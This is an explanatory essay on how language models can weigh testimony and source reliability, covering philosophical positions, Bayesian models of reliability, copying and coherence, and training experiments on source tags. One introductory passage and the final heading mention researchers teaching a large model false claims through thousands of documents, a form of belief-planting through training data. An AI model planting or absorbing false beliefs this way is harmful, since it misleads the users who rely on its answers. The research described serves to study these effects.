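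A model could reason this way about a large body of text. Ships' captains, Dutch colonial officials and weather stations far from Indonesia all left records that fit an enormous volcanic eruption at Krakatoa in August 1883. The captains had no obvious reason to invent it, and the weather stations recorded a jump in air pressure that their staff could not at first explain. All these records together are hard to explain unless the volcano erupted. The model doesn't rely on testimony for its starting point either, because it can observe what the texts contain.

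But reports often agree for reasons other than being true. Many writers have stated that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, probably because it is a good story and they read it somewhere. Sincere people can also judge from unrepresentative evidence. *Inferring and Explaining* gives the example of someone who recommends a friend as a good teacher after watching him teach only advanced courses to students who already cared about the subject. To choose between such explanations, a model needs to know how people lie, copy and misjudge, and how eruptions affect barometers, all of which it learned from text. So inference to the best explanation gives the model reasons to prefer some reports to others, but a strict reductionist can still trace those reasons back to testimony.

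The model can also check a few things first-hand, such as arithmetic and code. Suppose a news story says that 110 of 250 residents, or 40%, oppose a new road. The model can work out that 110 is 44% of 250 and lower its trust in the story. It could also build a track record for a programming site by running the site's examples. This kind of evidence satisfies even the strict principle, but it is limited to what the model can check.

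Judging a source by the claims a model can check is of limited use, because Coady's objection about too few checks applies even more strongly to models than to people. People can check at least some claims about shops, weather and neighbours, while a model can mostly check claims about mathematics and software. As Fricker stresses, accuracy doesn't carry over reliably between subjects, so a site with flawless code may be very unreliable on nutrition. Checkable claims give a model better reasons to distrust a source than to trust it, since a wrong percentage is evidence of carelessness but a correct one shows only that the arithmetic was right.

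The third way out relies on the people who build the model. A team could compare the model's answers about local weather with thermometers for a year and find that nearly all were right. Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, so it might count the model's weather beliefs as justified even if the model knew nothing about the test. The test would not satisfy Positive Reasons, which requires the hearer to have the reasons. If the team told the model the results, the model would be receiving more testimony.

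Even for a reliabilist, the designers' checks have to be of the right kind. For most subjects, a team compares the model's answers with a key that someone compiled from reference works, so the team would mark an answer correct if it repeated an error in those works. The team also tests only a limited range of questions and pages. If someone later writes a page to fool the model, Burge might say that the model keeps its entitlement until it has reason for suspicion, but that doesn't help the user who acts on the answer.

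These workarounds satisfy the strict principle for at most a small share of a model's beliefs. But most people would fail it too, if Lipton is right about brains and chemical labels, so failing it is little guide to whether anyone should rely on a model. Fricker requires less than the encyclopedia's wording suggests. She counts a judgement about a speaker as independently established if it doesn't rely on that speaker's testimony, and she accepts that testimony shaped the rest of the hearer's beliefs. A model could meet that standard by checking a local newspaper against court records and a rival paper.

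This seems the more useful version of reductionism for anyone building a system, but cross-checking sources can't expose an error they all share, and this weakness is greater for a model than for a person. A model that had read only European medical books from before 1800 would find broad agreement, among learned authors who had read each other, that bleeding helps with fevers. Its anchors in arithmetic would not help it find the error, whereas a doctor of the time could at least have counted how many of his patients died.

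### Does the presumption survive on the web?

Non-reductionism makes it much easier for a text-trained model to have justified beliefs. But the model's training text includes novels, advertisements and deliberate lies, each of which raises a different problem.

Fiction is the easiest of these in principle. Burge's principle covers only what someone presents as true, and a novelist doesn't present the plot that way, but the hearer has to recognize this. Graham points out that a hearer can understand an utterance's words and still be wrong about what kind of act it is. A chapter of a novel without its title page may look just like a memoir, and confusing the two is one of the mistakes Lackey imagines Sam making with the alien diary. So fiction doesn't refute the presumption, but a model can't apply it safely until it can tell which texts are presented as true.

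An advertiser presents claims as true but has an interest in them, which Hume listed as a ground for suspicion. A non-reductionist can treat that interest as a defeater for the slogan that a cream removes wrinkles in a week, and still accept the same page's statement that the cream comes in 50 ml tubes, since a company has little to gain by lying about the size.

Lies weaken the presumption of trust the most, because a competent liar removes the signs that would expose the lie. Non-reductionists can say that an ordinary reader deceived by a well-made fake has done nothing wrong. It is harder to say this of a model that can describe how content farms and propaganda sites work, since on Perrine's account such knowledge is part of what gives Sam his defeater. A model trained on the web has read about more kinds of fraud than any adult has encountered, so it should presumably be held to a higher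 standard.

The amount of falsehood also matters, regardless of whether the hearer can spot it. Fricker appeals to the rule that if a significant percentage of Fs are not G, you shouldn't conclude that something is G just because it is F. Applied to a whole web crawl, this rules out believing a page merely because it is on the web. Applied to narrower groups, the rule allows more trust in some pages, such as those that give a library's opening hours, most of which are probably right or were right once, than in those that promise to cure baldness, most of which are wrong. A presumption of trust can therefore still be justified, but only separately for each kind of claim, and someone has to find out how often each kind is true.

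A non-reductionist might reply that children start out believing people without any such survey, and we don't call them irrational. But children mostly hear from a few people who care about them and talk about things in the same room. Reid paired the tendency to believe with a tendency to tell the truth, and parents are a favourable case. People who post on a forum don't have a parent's reasons to be careful about what a model will come to believe. Whoever selects the training text comes closest to filling the parent's role, if anyone does.

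*The Value of Testimonial-Based Beliefs in the Face of AI-Generated Quasi-Testimony* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024), which is mainly about whether an AI system can give testimony, describes another protection for human hearers: human speakers are honest partly because others depend on them and will punish dishonesty with a loss of reputation. That gives some support to trusting a named local reporter by default. It gives much less to trusting an anonymous page, whose author has no reputation to lose, and still less when the only reader is a program that can't complain about being misled.

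### Watching for reasons to doubt

Some non-reductionists have answered the charge of gullibility by adding a condition to the presumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson hold that the hearer must both lack defeaters and be on the lookout for them. This means that the hearer would have noticed a sign of unreliability, had there been one, and withheld belief.

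In an example from Lackey, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truly and on excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes it, but he would have believed it even if he had massive evidence that Kevin was joking, so it seems wrong to say that he knows it.

During pretraining, a model is no better placed than Quinn, even if the page opens with a retraction notice. The notice may affect what the model learns to associate with the claim, but nothing in the procedure withholds the claim from the model. Whether training can produce a model that is good at spotting such notices later is a separate question.

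A model can do considerably better when it has been given the page it is answering from. It can detect that the page is a parody, that its date precedes the events it describes, that its figures don't add up, or that its author sells the product it describes. It can't hear a nervous voice, the kind of cue Fricker expects hearers to use. But if Michaelian is right that watching speakers adds little, this is a smaller handicap than it seems.

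A developer can also test for this watchfulness more directly in a model than anyone could in a person. The developer gives the model a page and records how confidently it repeats the main claim, then starts again with the same page plus one sentence, such as a note that the publisher has withdrawn the article, and checks whether the confidence falls. Because the model need not remember the first trial, this comparison is very close to the one that Goldberg and Henderson's condition describes. Other trials should add an irrelevant sentence instead, to check that the model doesn't lose confidence after any change.

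Fricker argues that a right to believe a speaker isn't presumptive if it comes with a duty to watch for signs of untrustworthiness, since a presumptive right was supposed to excuse the hearer from that work. She would say that the hearer assesses every speaker, starting from the hypothesis that the speaker is trustworthy. For someone building a system, both descriptions lead to nearly the same design, in which the system checks each report for warning signs and believes it if there are none. The descriptions still differ on how many subjects this design may cover.

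### A claim on a single unknown website

Suppose a user asks when the old footbridge in a small village closed. The model searches and finds only one page that mentions the closure. The page has no named author and is on a website the model doesn't recognize. It says that the council closed the bridge in 1987 after a flood, and nothing on the page looks wrong. Another page on the same site says that a common herb cures diabetes.

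| Position | The footbridge | The herb |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reductionism | Withhold belief, since the model has no grounds outside testimony | Withhold belief |
| Local reductionism (Fricker) | Withhold belief until there is some sign of who wrote the page and how they would know | Withhold belief |
| Simple presumptive right | Believe that it closed in 1987 | Reject the claim, because medical knowledge is a defeater |
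| Presumptive right with a lookout for defeaters | Believe it, if the model would have noticed signs of unreliability | Reject the claim |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Belief is justified only if the page is in fact reliable and the model has some reason of its own to rely on it | Reject the claim |

Once the model has seen the page about the herb, it has a reason to doubt the site's standards, so a careful non-reductionist would trust the site's date for the footbridge less. A non-reductionist who looks only at the page with the date would miss this.

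On Lackey's view, whether the model's belief about the bridge is justified depends partly on whether the unknown author is reliable, which the model can't determine from one page. But it can tell the user that the date comes from a single website it doesn't recognize. A user who lives in the village may know who runs the site and whether that person is reliable.

People on every side of the debate can accept the model reporting the claim with its source. The model has read the page directly, so even a strict reductionist could accept "this website gives 1987." They still disagree over whether the model may also say in its own voice that the bridge closed in 1987. The claim about the herb needs more than a source, because the model has strong reasons to think it false and a reader could be hurt by acting on it. If the model mentions that claim at all, it should give its reasons for thinking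 it false.

Fricker observes that people check credentials more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone planning a walk can tolerate a doubtful date for a footbridge, but a lawyer preparing a claim against the council can't, and the model often has no information about which of them is asking. The model should also cite a source because it may give the same date to everyone who asks, not just to a few friends as a person would. A non-reductionist might call this fussy, since people constantly repeat such details after reading one page.

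## Calculating how reliable sources are and what their agreement shows

A model that finds one unfamiliar web page dating a footbridge's closure to 1987 has to decide how much more likely the page makes that date. Probability theory gives an exact answer, given how likely the date was beforehand and how reliable the page is. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating the page's reliability is much harder, and most methods require some trust from the start.

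### One report from a source of known reliability

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, because it is nine times as likely to be false as true. When a source asserts the claim, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how reliable the source is. Suppose a website asserts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or 0.31. The claim is still probably false, even though a fairly good source has asserted it. In this calculation, an unusual claim starts with lower odds but the report is equally strong evidence for it, whereas Hume thought that reports of unusual events were weaker evidence.

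A source's reliability depends on how readily it reports false claims as well as true ones. A gossip site that prints every merger rumour will have reported every real merger, but if it prints false rumours just as readily, its ratio is 1 and its readers learn nothing. A source that always lies has a ratio of 0, but the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann point out in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that it is as informative as a truthful source if you know that it lies.

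### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

Nobody has measured these percentages for the footbridge page. Bovens and Hartmann show how to handle such cases in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by treating reliability as a second unknown alongside the claim. A source is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable source always reports the facts correctly. An unreliable source says "yes" with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. They designed the model for laboratory instruments, but it works equally well for a witness or a website.

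A source is reliable with probability r, and an unreliable source says "yes" with probability a whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, a reliable source says "yes" and an unreliable one might, so the probability of a "yes" is r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can say "yes", so the probability is (1 − r)a. When r and a are both 0.5, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

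The report is also evidence about the source. If the claim had a prior probability *h*, then a reliable source would say "yes" with probability h and an unreliable one with probability a. By Bayes' rule:

new trust = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

If a claim has a prior of 0.1, the report raises its odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25, while trust in the source falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. If the prior is 0.9, the claim's probability rises to 0.96 and trust rises to 0.64. In general, trust rises when h, the claim's prior probability, is greater than a, the probability that an unreliable source would assert it.

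People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short messages, such as advice to treat a severe cough with Valium or with plenty of fluids. The adviser was a clinical nurse specialist for some participants and a drug addict for others. People gave a message more weight if its source seemed reliable, and they trusted a source less if it said something unexpected.

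The value of a makes a large difference when a claim is specific. Suppose the footbridge could have closed in any of 50 equally likely years, and an unreliable website would pick a year at random. Then h and a are both 0.02. If r is 0.5, a single page naming 1987 raises the probability of that year from 0.02 to 0.51, because a guessing website would rarely have picked it. Trust in the page stays at 0.5. But real mistakes aren't spread evenly over the years. People write 1988 for 1987, or give the date when a replacement bridge opened, so a specific answer is somewhat weaker evidence than in this calculation.

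### Sources that are systematically wrong

In this model the worst a source can do is answer at random. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed another that also covers sources that are usually wrong, whether through lying or through some consistent error. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, explain its rules. The hearer considers every possible accuracy *x*, from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (no better than a coin) to 0 (always wrong), and gives each a weight. If the weighted average is M, a report has a likelihood ratio of M/(1 − M). The hearer then adjusts each weight by how well that accuracy predicted the report:

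new weight of x ∝ old weight × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)]

The table compares the two models after one "yes". In Olsson's model, the hearer's weights rise in proportion to x, which gives a starting average trust of 0.67.

| Prior of the claim | Belief, if unreliable means random | Trust (was 0.50) | Belief, if sources can be systematically wrong | Trust (was 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
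| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The models differ more when a source makes several claims. If the source in the first row then makes an equally unlikely claim about another subject, the hearer's trust in it drops to 0.45 in Olsson's model. If it made a third claim with a prior of 0.1, the hearer would lower that claim's probability to 0.08, because the hearer now treats the source's word as evidence for the opposite. That might be the right attitude to a propaganda outlet, but the hearer reached it without finding out that any of the claims was false.

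Vallinder and Olsson also derive that a report leaves belief in the claim unchanged if trust in the source is exactly 0.5, and leaves trust unchanged if belief in the claim is exactly 0.5. If a hearer starts out neutral about both, neither will change, however many reports the source makes.

### Grading sources by one's own beliefs

In both models, the hearer judges a source by how well its reports fit what the hearer already thinks. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) contrasts this with judging a source by outcomes, as the makers of a pregnancy test can do by comparing its results with who turned out to be pregnant. Hearers often have no such record, so the researchers tested how well hearers could judge sources without one.

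They simulated a hearer who gets ten reports about one claim from a single source, and varied the source's true accuracy from 0 to 1. The hearer started with a belief of 0.5 in the claim and trust of about two-thirds in the source. They ran the simulation with a version of each model that processes reports one at a time, and with a hearer who kept trust fixed at 0.66 whatever the source said. Hearers who revised their trust were barely more accurate than the one who never did.

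None of them could handle a source that was usually wrong. The first false report makes the hearer lean towards the falsehood, so the second seems less surprising and raises the hearer's trust in the source. By the tenth report, the hearer is confident of something false and considers the source reliable. Olsson's model can in principle represent a liar, but a hearer who starts out mildly trusting cannot recognize one whose lies are consistent.

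Merdes and colleagues then told the hearers how often claims of this kind were true. This helped the hearer in Olsson's model when its sources were usually wrong. But when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, the same hearer did worse with good sources than the hearer with fixed trust, because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it virtually ignored the reports.

A further danger is that hearers who disagree about a claim can come to disagree about its source too. In the first model, suppose one hearer gives a claim a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and both read it on the same website. The first now trusts the site at 0.64 and the second at 0.17, so they will react very differently to whatever it publishes next. Collins and colleagues note that groups of simulated hearers built on Olsson's model typically split into opposing camps.

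A text-trained model has another problem, because its prior beliefs came from the kinds of sources it would be grading. If its medical books all recommended bleeding for fevers, it would lower its trust in a doctor who reported that most of the patients he bled had died. Grading sources by outcomes is safer when outcomes are available, though a text-only model learns about outcomes only from other reports.

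Updating on one report at a time also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. Suppose a source in the first model, with r and a at 0.5, says "yes" and then "no" about a claim with a prior of 0.1. A reliable source never contradicts itself, so the source must be answering at random and belief should return to 0.1. But a hearer who updates after each report, keeping only the latest belief and trust, ends up at 0.19. If the "no" comes first, the hearer ends up at 0.15. Considering all the reports together avoids this error, but Merdes and colleagues show that the result then depends on the hearer's initial trust, and that this influence persists as more reports arrive.

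### Independent reports and copies

When independent sources assert the same claim, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three websites that each have a ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 64, which raises the odds of a claim from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 0.88. If the second and third websites copied the first, the probability stays at the 0.31 that the first website alone supports. The copies would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so each has a ratio of 1. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) cites Alvin Goldman's proof of this result for witnesses who repeat other witnesses.

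Between these extremes, suppose the second and third sites each have a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise check for themselves. Once the first site has asserted the claim, each later site repeats it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Each later report therefore has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The combined ratio for all three reports is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which brings the claim's probability to 0.50.

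| How three websites came to make the same claim | Probability (was 0.10) |
|---|---|
| Each checked for itself | 0.88 |
| Two had an even chance of copying the first | 0.50 |
| Two copied the first | 0.31 |

Independence here doesn't mean that the reports are unrelated. Two good thermometers in the same room agree because they measure the same air. They are independent if, once you know the temperature, one reading tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, for reports E₁ and E₂ of a claim A:

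P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

Bovens and Hartmann use a murder case to show two ways sources can fail to be independent. One source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The sources may have met beforehand to agree on a story. Or they may never have met, but all saw only the jacket and two guessed the rest from it. Software that looks for shared wording could catch a copied story, but would probably miss two writers who drew different conclusions from the same press photograph.

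Copied reports can still be evidence. Vallinder and Olsson mention a case in which many people believe in global warming because they defer to the same expert. Their reports depend on each other, yet it seems that the number of people who defer should count for something. One explanation is that people choose whom to follow. If an editor reprints 90% of the true press releases that arrive and 60% of the false ones, a true release is 1.5 times as likely to be reprinted as a false one. A reprint is therefore some evidence that the release is true, even though the editor has added no facts. A program that reprints everything adds no evidence, because it reprints true and false releases at the same rate.

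Agreement is especially strong evidence when the claim is specific. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, describe "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely report from several independent witnesses deserves more confidence than a likelier one would. For example, the vague claim that the footbridge closed in the second half of the 50 years has a prior of 0.5, and an unreliable page would assert it half the time. One page making that claim raises its probability to 0.75, while one page saying the footbridge closed in 1987 raises the probability of that year to only 0.51. When two independent pages agree, the vague claim reaches 0.90 but the exact year reaches 0.98, because two unreliable pages would very rarely pick the same year.

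It might seem that two sources must be better than one source consulted twice. In the model from Bovens and Hartmann, that is true only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

When r and a are both 0.5, two "yes" reports raise a claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.50 if they come from different sources, and to 0.36 if they come from the same one. When both are 0.2, two reports from the same source raise it more, to 0.45, compared with 0.36 for different sources. This is because an unreliable source that seldom says "yes" is unlikely to say it twice, so the second "yes" greatly increases trust in the source. But this applies only if the source checks the claim again each time, like an instrument taking a second measurement. Two articles on one website usually don't meet this condition, because they draw on the same notes.

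### What it shows when a story fits together

Sources often say different things that fit together, and people find this persuasive. Olsson gives the example of three witnesses of doubtful reliability to a robbery. One says that John was at the scene, another that he owns a gun, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. Most people would suspect John, even if they wouldn't believe any one of the witnesses alone.

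The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why it can be reasonable to believe unreliable sources when they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his discussion of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Independent liars would hardly ever choose the same false story, because there are so many to choose from. Lewis compared this to drawing the one white marble from a very large number, time after time. He added that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own.

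In 1985, Laurence BonJour argued that Lewis's own example showed this condition to be unnecessary. If the witnesses were truly independent, he thought, enough agreement would eventually leave truth as the only explanation. But with independence defined as above, Lewis was right, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. A report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of ones multiplied together is still 1. (Michael Huemer, who published an early proof of this, later rejected the standard definitions of independence and credibility that it uses.)

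So agreement can increase credibility but can't create it. One might still hope that, with decent independent sources, a more coherent story is always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee this. In one of their examples, two stories each consist of three claims, and each claim comes from a separate source:

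| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three claims are true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Belief in the whole story, if each source has a ratio of 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Belief in the whole story, if each source has a ratio of 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

If w₀ to w₃ are the four prior probabilities in a column and L is the likelihood ratio, then

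belief in the whole story = w₀ / (w₀ + w₁/L + w₂/L² + w₃/L³)

Good sources rarely make false claims, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is more likely in story A. Weak sources make two false claims fairly often, which counts heavily against story B. Which story deserves more belief therefore depends on how good the sources are. A coherence score computed from the claims alone has to rank the stories the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

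Coherence is still useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, by nearly all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent story was more probable in most cases. Reports that don't fit together are also often worth checking again. But Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality, so a program that rates stories by coherence could rate fiction above honest witness statements.

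### What happens as a claim passes from one source to the next

A claim often reaches a model through a chain of people. Suppose each retelling has a 10% chance of reversing the claim, so that "the bridge is safe" becomes "the bridge is unsafe" or the other way round. A second reversal restores the original, and the probability that the claim is still right after n retellings is

½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ

This gives an accuracy of 90% after one retelling, 76% after three and 66% after five. By then the likelihood ratio is only about 2, although everyone in the chain was 90% accurate. With more retellings, accuracy approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

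Retelling affects a date differently because the errors are spread over many possible years. If each retelling has a 10% chance of changing 1987 to one of 49 other years, the right year survives five retellings only about 59% of the time, but each wrong year has a probability of less than 1%. Someone who can find a few separate chains of retellings could recover the original date by looking for the year that recurs.

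The chains have to be separate starting with the first report. If ten websites all descend from one newspaper article, comparing them can correct mistakes introduced after the article, but not mistakes in the article itself. If the claim had a prior probability of 0.1 and the article has a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability can't rise above 0.31 however many websites descend from the article, unless someone along the way added information.

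Support for a claim can also be weaker when a source reports evidence for the claim rather than the claim itself. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells you that a blood test found a raised marker for a disease. The doctor, who probably got the result from a laboratory, may report it accurately, and you may still be healthy. Bovens and Hartmann work out a case with h, r and a all at 0.5, in which the evidence appears three-quarters of the time if the hypothesis is true and a quarter of the time if it is false. A report of the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.625, whereas a report of the hypothesis itself from the same source would raise it to 0.75.

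### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases in which several doctors record different answers about the same patients and nobody knows the right ones. It estimates the answers and the doctors' error rates together:

1. Guess each answer, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, calculate how often each source makes each kind of mistake.
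3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to sources that seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With three sources answering yes-or-no questions, ordinary algebra shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose the sources are independent and equally accurate on true and false claims. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and c stands for 2p − 1, then

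2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = c₁c₂

If Alice and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Alice and Carol on 66%, and Ben and Carol on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Alice and dividing by the third gives c² = 0.64 for her, so c is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same method, which doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, shows that Ben is right 80% of the time and Carol 70%.

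Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the same general idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They rated pages by whether the facts on them were correct, whereas search engines had traditionally relied on outside signals such as links from other pages. The team estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages from 2.8 billion facts extracted by software. The software sometimes made extraction errors, and a page shouldn't lose trust if the software mistakes "born in Paris, Texas" for Paris, France, so the team's statistical model had to distinguish the software's errors from those on the page. The model reliably recovered the true trust levels on artificial data, and a manual check of some of the real results supported it.

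Copying can make the results of methods like these badly wrong. Suppose Carol stops doing her own work and copies everything from Ben. They now agree on every question, and Alice agrees with each of them on 74%. The formula then gives Ben and Carol an accuracy of 100% and cuts Alice's to 74%, although she is still right 90% of the time and they are right only 80% of the time. A group of websites that reprint each other could gain a near-perfect rating in the same way and lower the rating of a better site that works alone. Anyone using such a method has to detect copying first or include it in the calculation.

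### The mirror image

Alice's result is also ambiguous, because the equation c² = 0.64 has two solutions, 0.8 and −0.8. If the second is right, Alice is correct 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carol 30%. They would agree exactly as often as under the first solution, because people also agree when they are both wrong.

More data can't settle which solution is right. Let π be the proportion of claims that are true. The probability that Alice and Ben say "yes" while Carol says "no" is

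π p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + (1 − π)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃

Replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p, and π with 1 − π, swaps the two terms and leaves their sum unchanged. The same is true for every other pattern of answers and any number of sources, so a world in which most sources are mostly right fits the data exactly as well as its mirror image, in which they are mostly wrong. This is a mathematical form of the philosophers' objection that checking testimony against testimony is circular.

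Dawid and Skene's procedure normally reaches the ordinary solution because it starts from a majority vote, which assumes that most sources are more often right than wrong. If it started from the opposite of every majority answer, it would reach the mirror-image solution just as readily. The same ambiguity explains why the simulated hearers in Merdes and colleagues' study couldn't recognize a consistent liar.

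The default assumption is reasonable. Merdes and colleagues argue that communication wouldn't be worthwhile unless what people said was, on average, more likely to be true than false. But their argument is about people in general, and it is weaker for a set of pages written to deceive. The assumption also doesn't come from the agreement data, so whoever builds the system has to add it, either explicitly or through the choice of starting point.

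A single outside check can replace the assumption. Suppose someone verifies one answer first-hand and finds that Alice, Ben and Carol all had it right. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the ordinary solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the mirror image, so the check favours the ordinary solution by 84 to 1.

But if a system estimates reliability separately for each subject, as it probably should, then each subject has its own mirror image. A text-trained model can rule out the mirror image for arithmetic by doing the sums. For medicine, someone has to check at least a few answers against what happened to patients, or assume that medical sources are mostly right.

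## Learning from good and bad sources during training

Someone who weighs reports by Bayes' rule can keep a separate reliability estimate for each source. A language model in training has no such list, but earlier training might lead it to learn more from a reliable page than from an unreliable one. One group of researchers has produced this effect on a small scale. Another group taught a much larger model false claims through thousands of documents, and a warning at the top of each document often made little difference.

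### What next-word prediction rewards

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple formula for a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. If the documents have no labels, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

Suppose 95% of encyclopedia pages about a footbridge say it closed in 1987, but only 20% of forum posts do. If a document's opening words suggest a 90% chance that it is an encyclopedia page and a 10% chance that it is a forum post, the model should give 1987 a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If those chances are reversed, the probability drops to 0.275. Both are good predictions of what the document will say, but not estimates of when the bridge closed. A model could predict text very well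 by learning what each kind of source says without learning which is right.

Pages on the same subject help to predict one another, so a model may predict better if it learns more from some sources than from others. Suppose a later page answers a yes-or-no question. If the model has to guess the answer, its average loss is one bit. If it has learned the answer from a site that agrees with later pages 90% of the time, the average loss falls to 0.47 bits. If the site agrees with them only half the time, learning its answer doesn't reduce the loss. A model that learned more from the first site would therefore predict better overall. But the improvement comes from agreement with other text, so learning from a site that repeats a popular mistake also improves prediction.

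Small networks can learn a weight of this kind. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) reports training them on a numerical task in which a description hinted at the answer. The hints were fully reliable for some networks and 90% or 99% reliable for others. Each network weighted the hint roughly by its reliability in training, and kept doing so when the reliability changed in the test, because the hint alone gave no sign of the change. But each network was trained with only one level of reliability, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn separate weights for two sources.

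### Random tags with a track record

The first clear demonstration of that came from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and *fine-tuned* it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text. The text concerned 4,000 famous people, whose names the researchers replaced with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some documents were definitions, saying which person an alias stood for. Others were questions about an alias, with answers. Each definition began with a tag, another random string, which played the part of a source. The training had two stages:

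1. In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the questions. If one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted. If one identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. There were no questions about these aliases, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

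When the researchers then tested the model on the new aliases, it answered more questions correctly about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. All the new definitions were equally consistent with the test answers, so the difference must have come from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage. The gap was small, but it persisted across 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned later, though no one had designed it to.

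In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. This may be partly because the quiz relies on facts that smaller models lack, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. In a version that used only numbers and so didn't require such facts, a far smaller model trained from scratch also showed the effect, though weakly.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted which first-stage definitions were correct. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. It did this even though its training questions contradicted the false definitions. The model gave more weight to a source's reputation than to contrary evidence, which helps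 when that evidence is a stray error but does harm when the source is wrong.

In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. When they ran all the training in one stage, it did better on those with the reliable tag, but they don't know why the order matters. For direct questions about the name, at least, the two-stage experiment is better evidence that the model learned to discount a bad source than that it learned to give extra weight to a good one.

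The researchers offer two explanations of the main effect, which could both be right. First, training may move the model to settings where an adjustment that helps it predict a reliable-tag definition also helps it answer the matching questions. In their measurements, the directions of these adjustments were more closely aligned for the reliable tag. Second, the model may store definitions from the two sources in different places and learn to draw more on one of them. To test this, they tried to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal activity as it processed a question, but they could not do so with the standard word order. A model may therefore rely more on one source without keeping a usable record that a claim came from it, and it would then be unable to explain to a user why it was confident.

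"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the questions in the training data. If the questions had come from a conspiracy site, the tag that agreed with the conspiracy would have gained the advantage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about this, since widespread misunderstandings also support one another. This is the same mirror-image problem, and more training text doesn't remove it.

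### False facts in 40,000 documents

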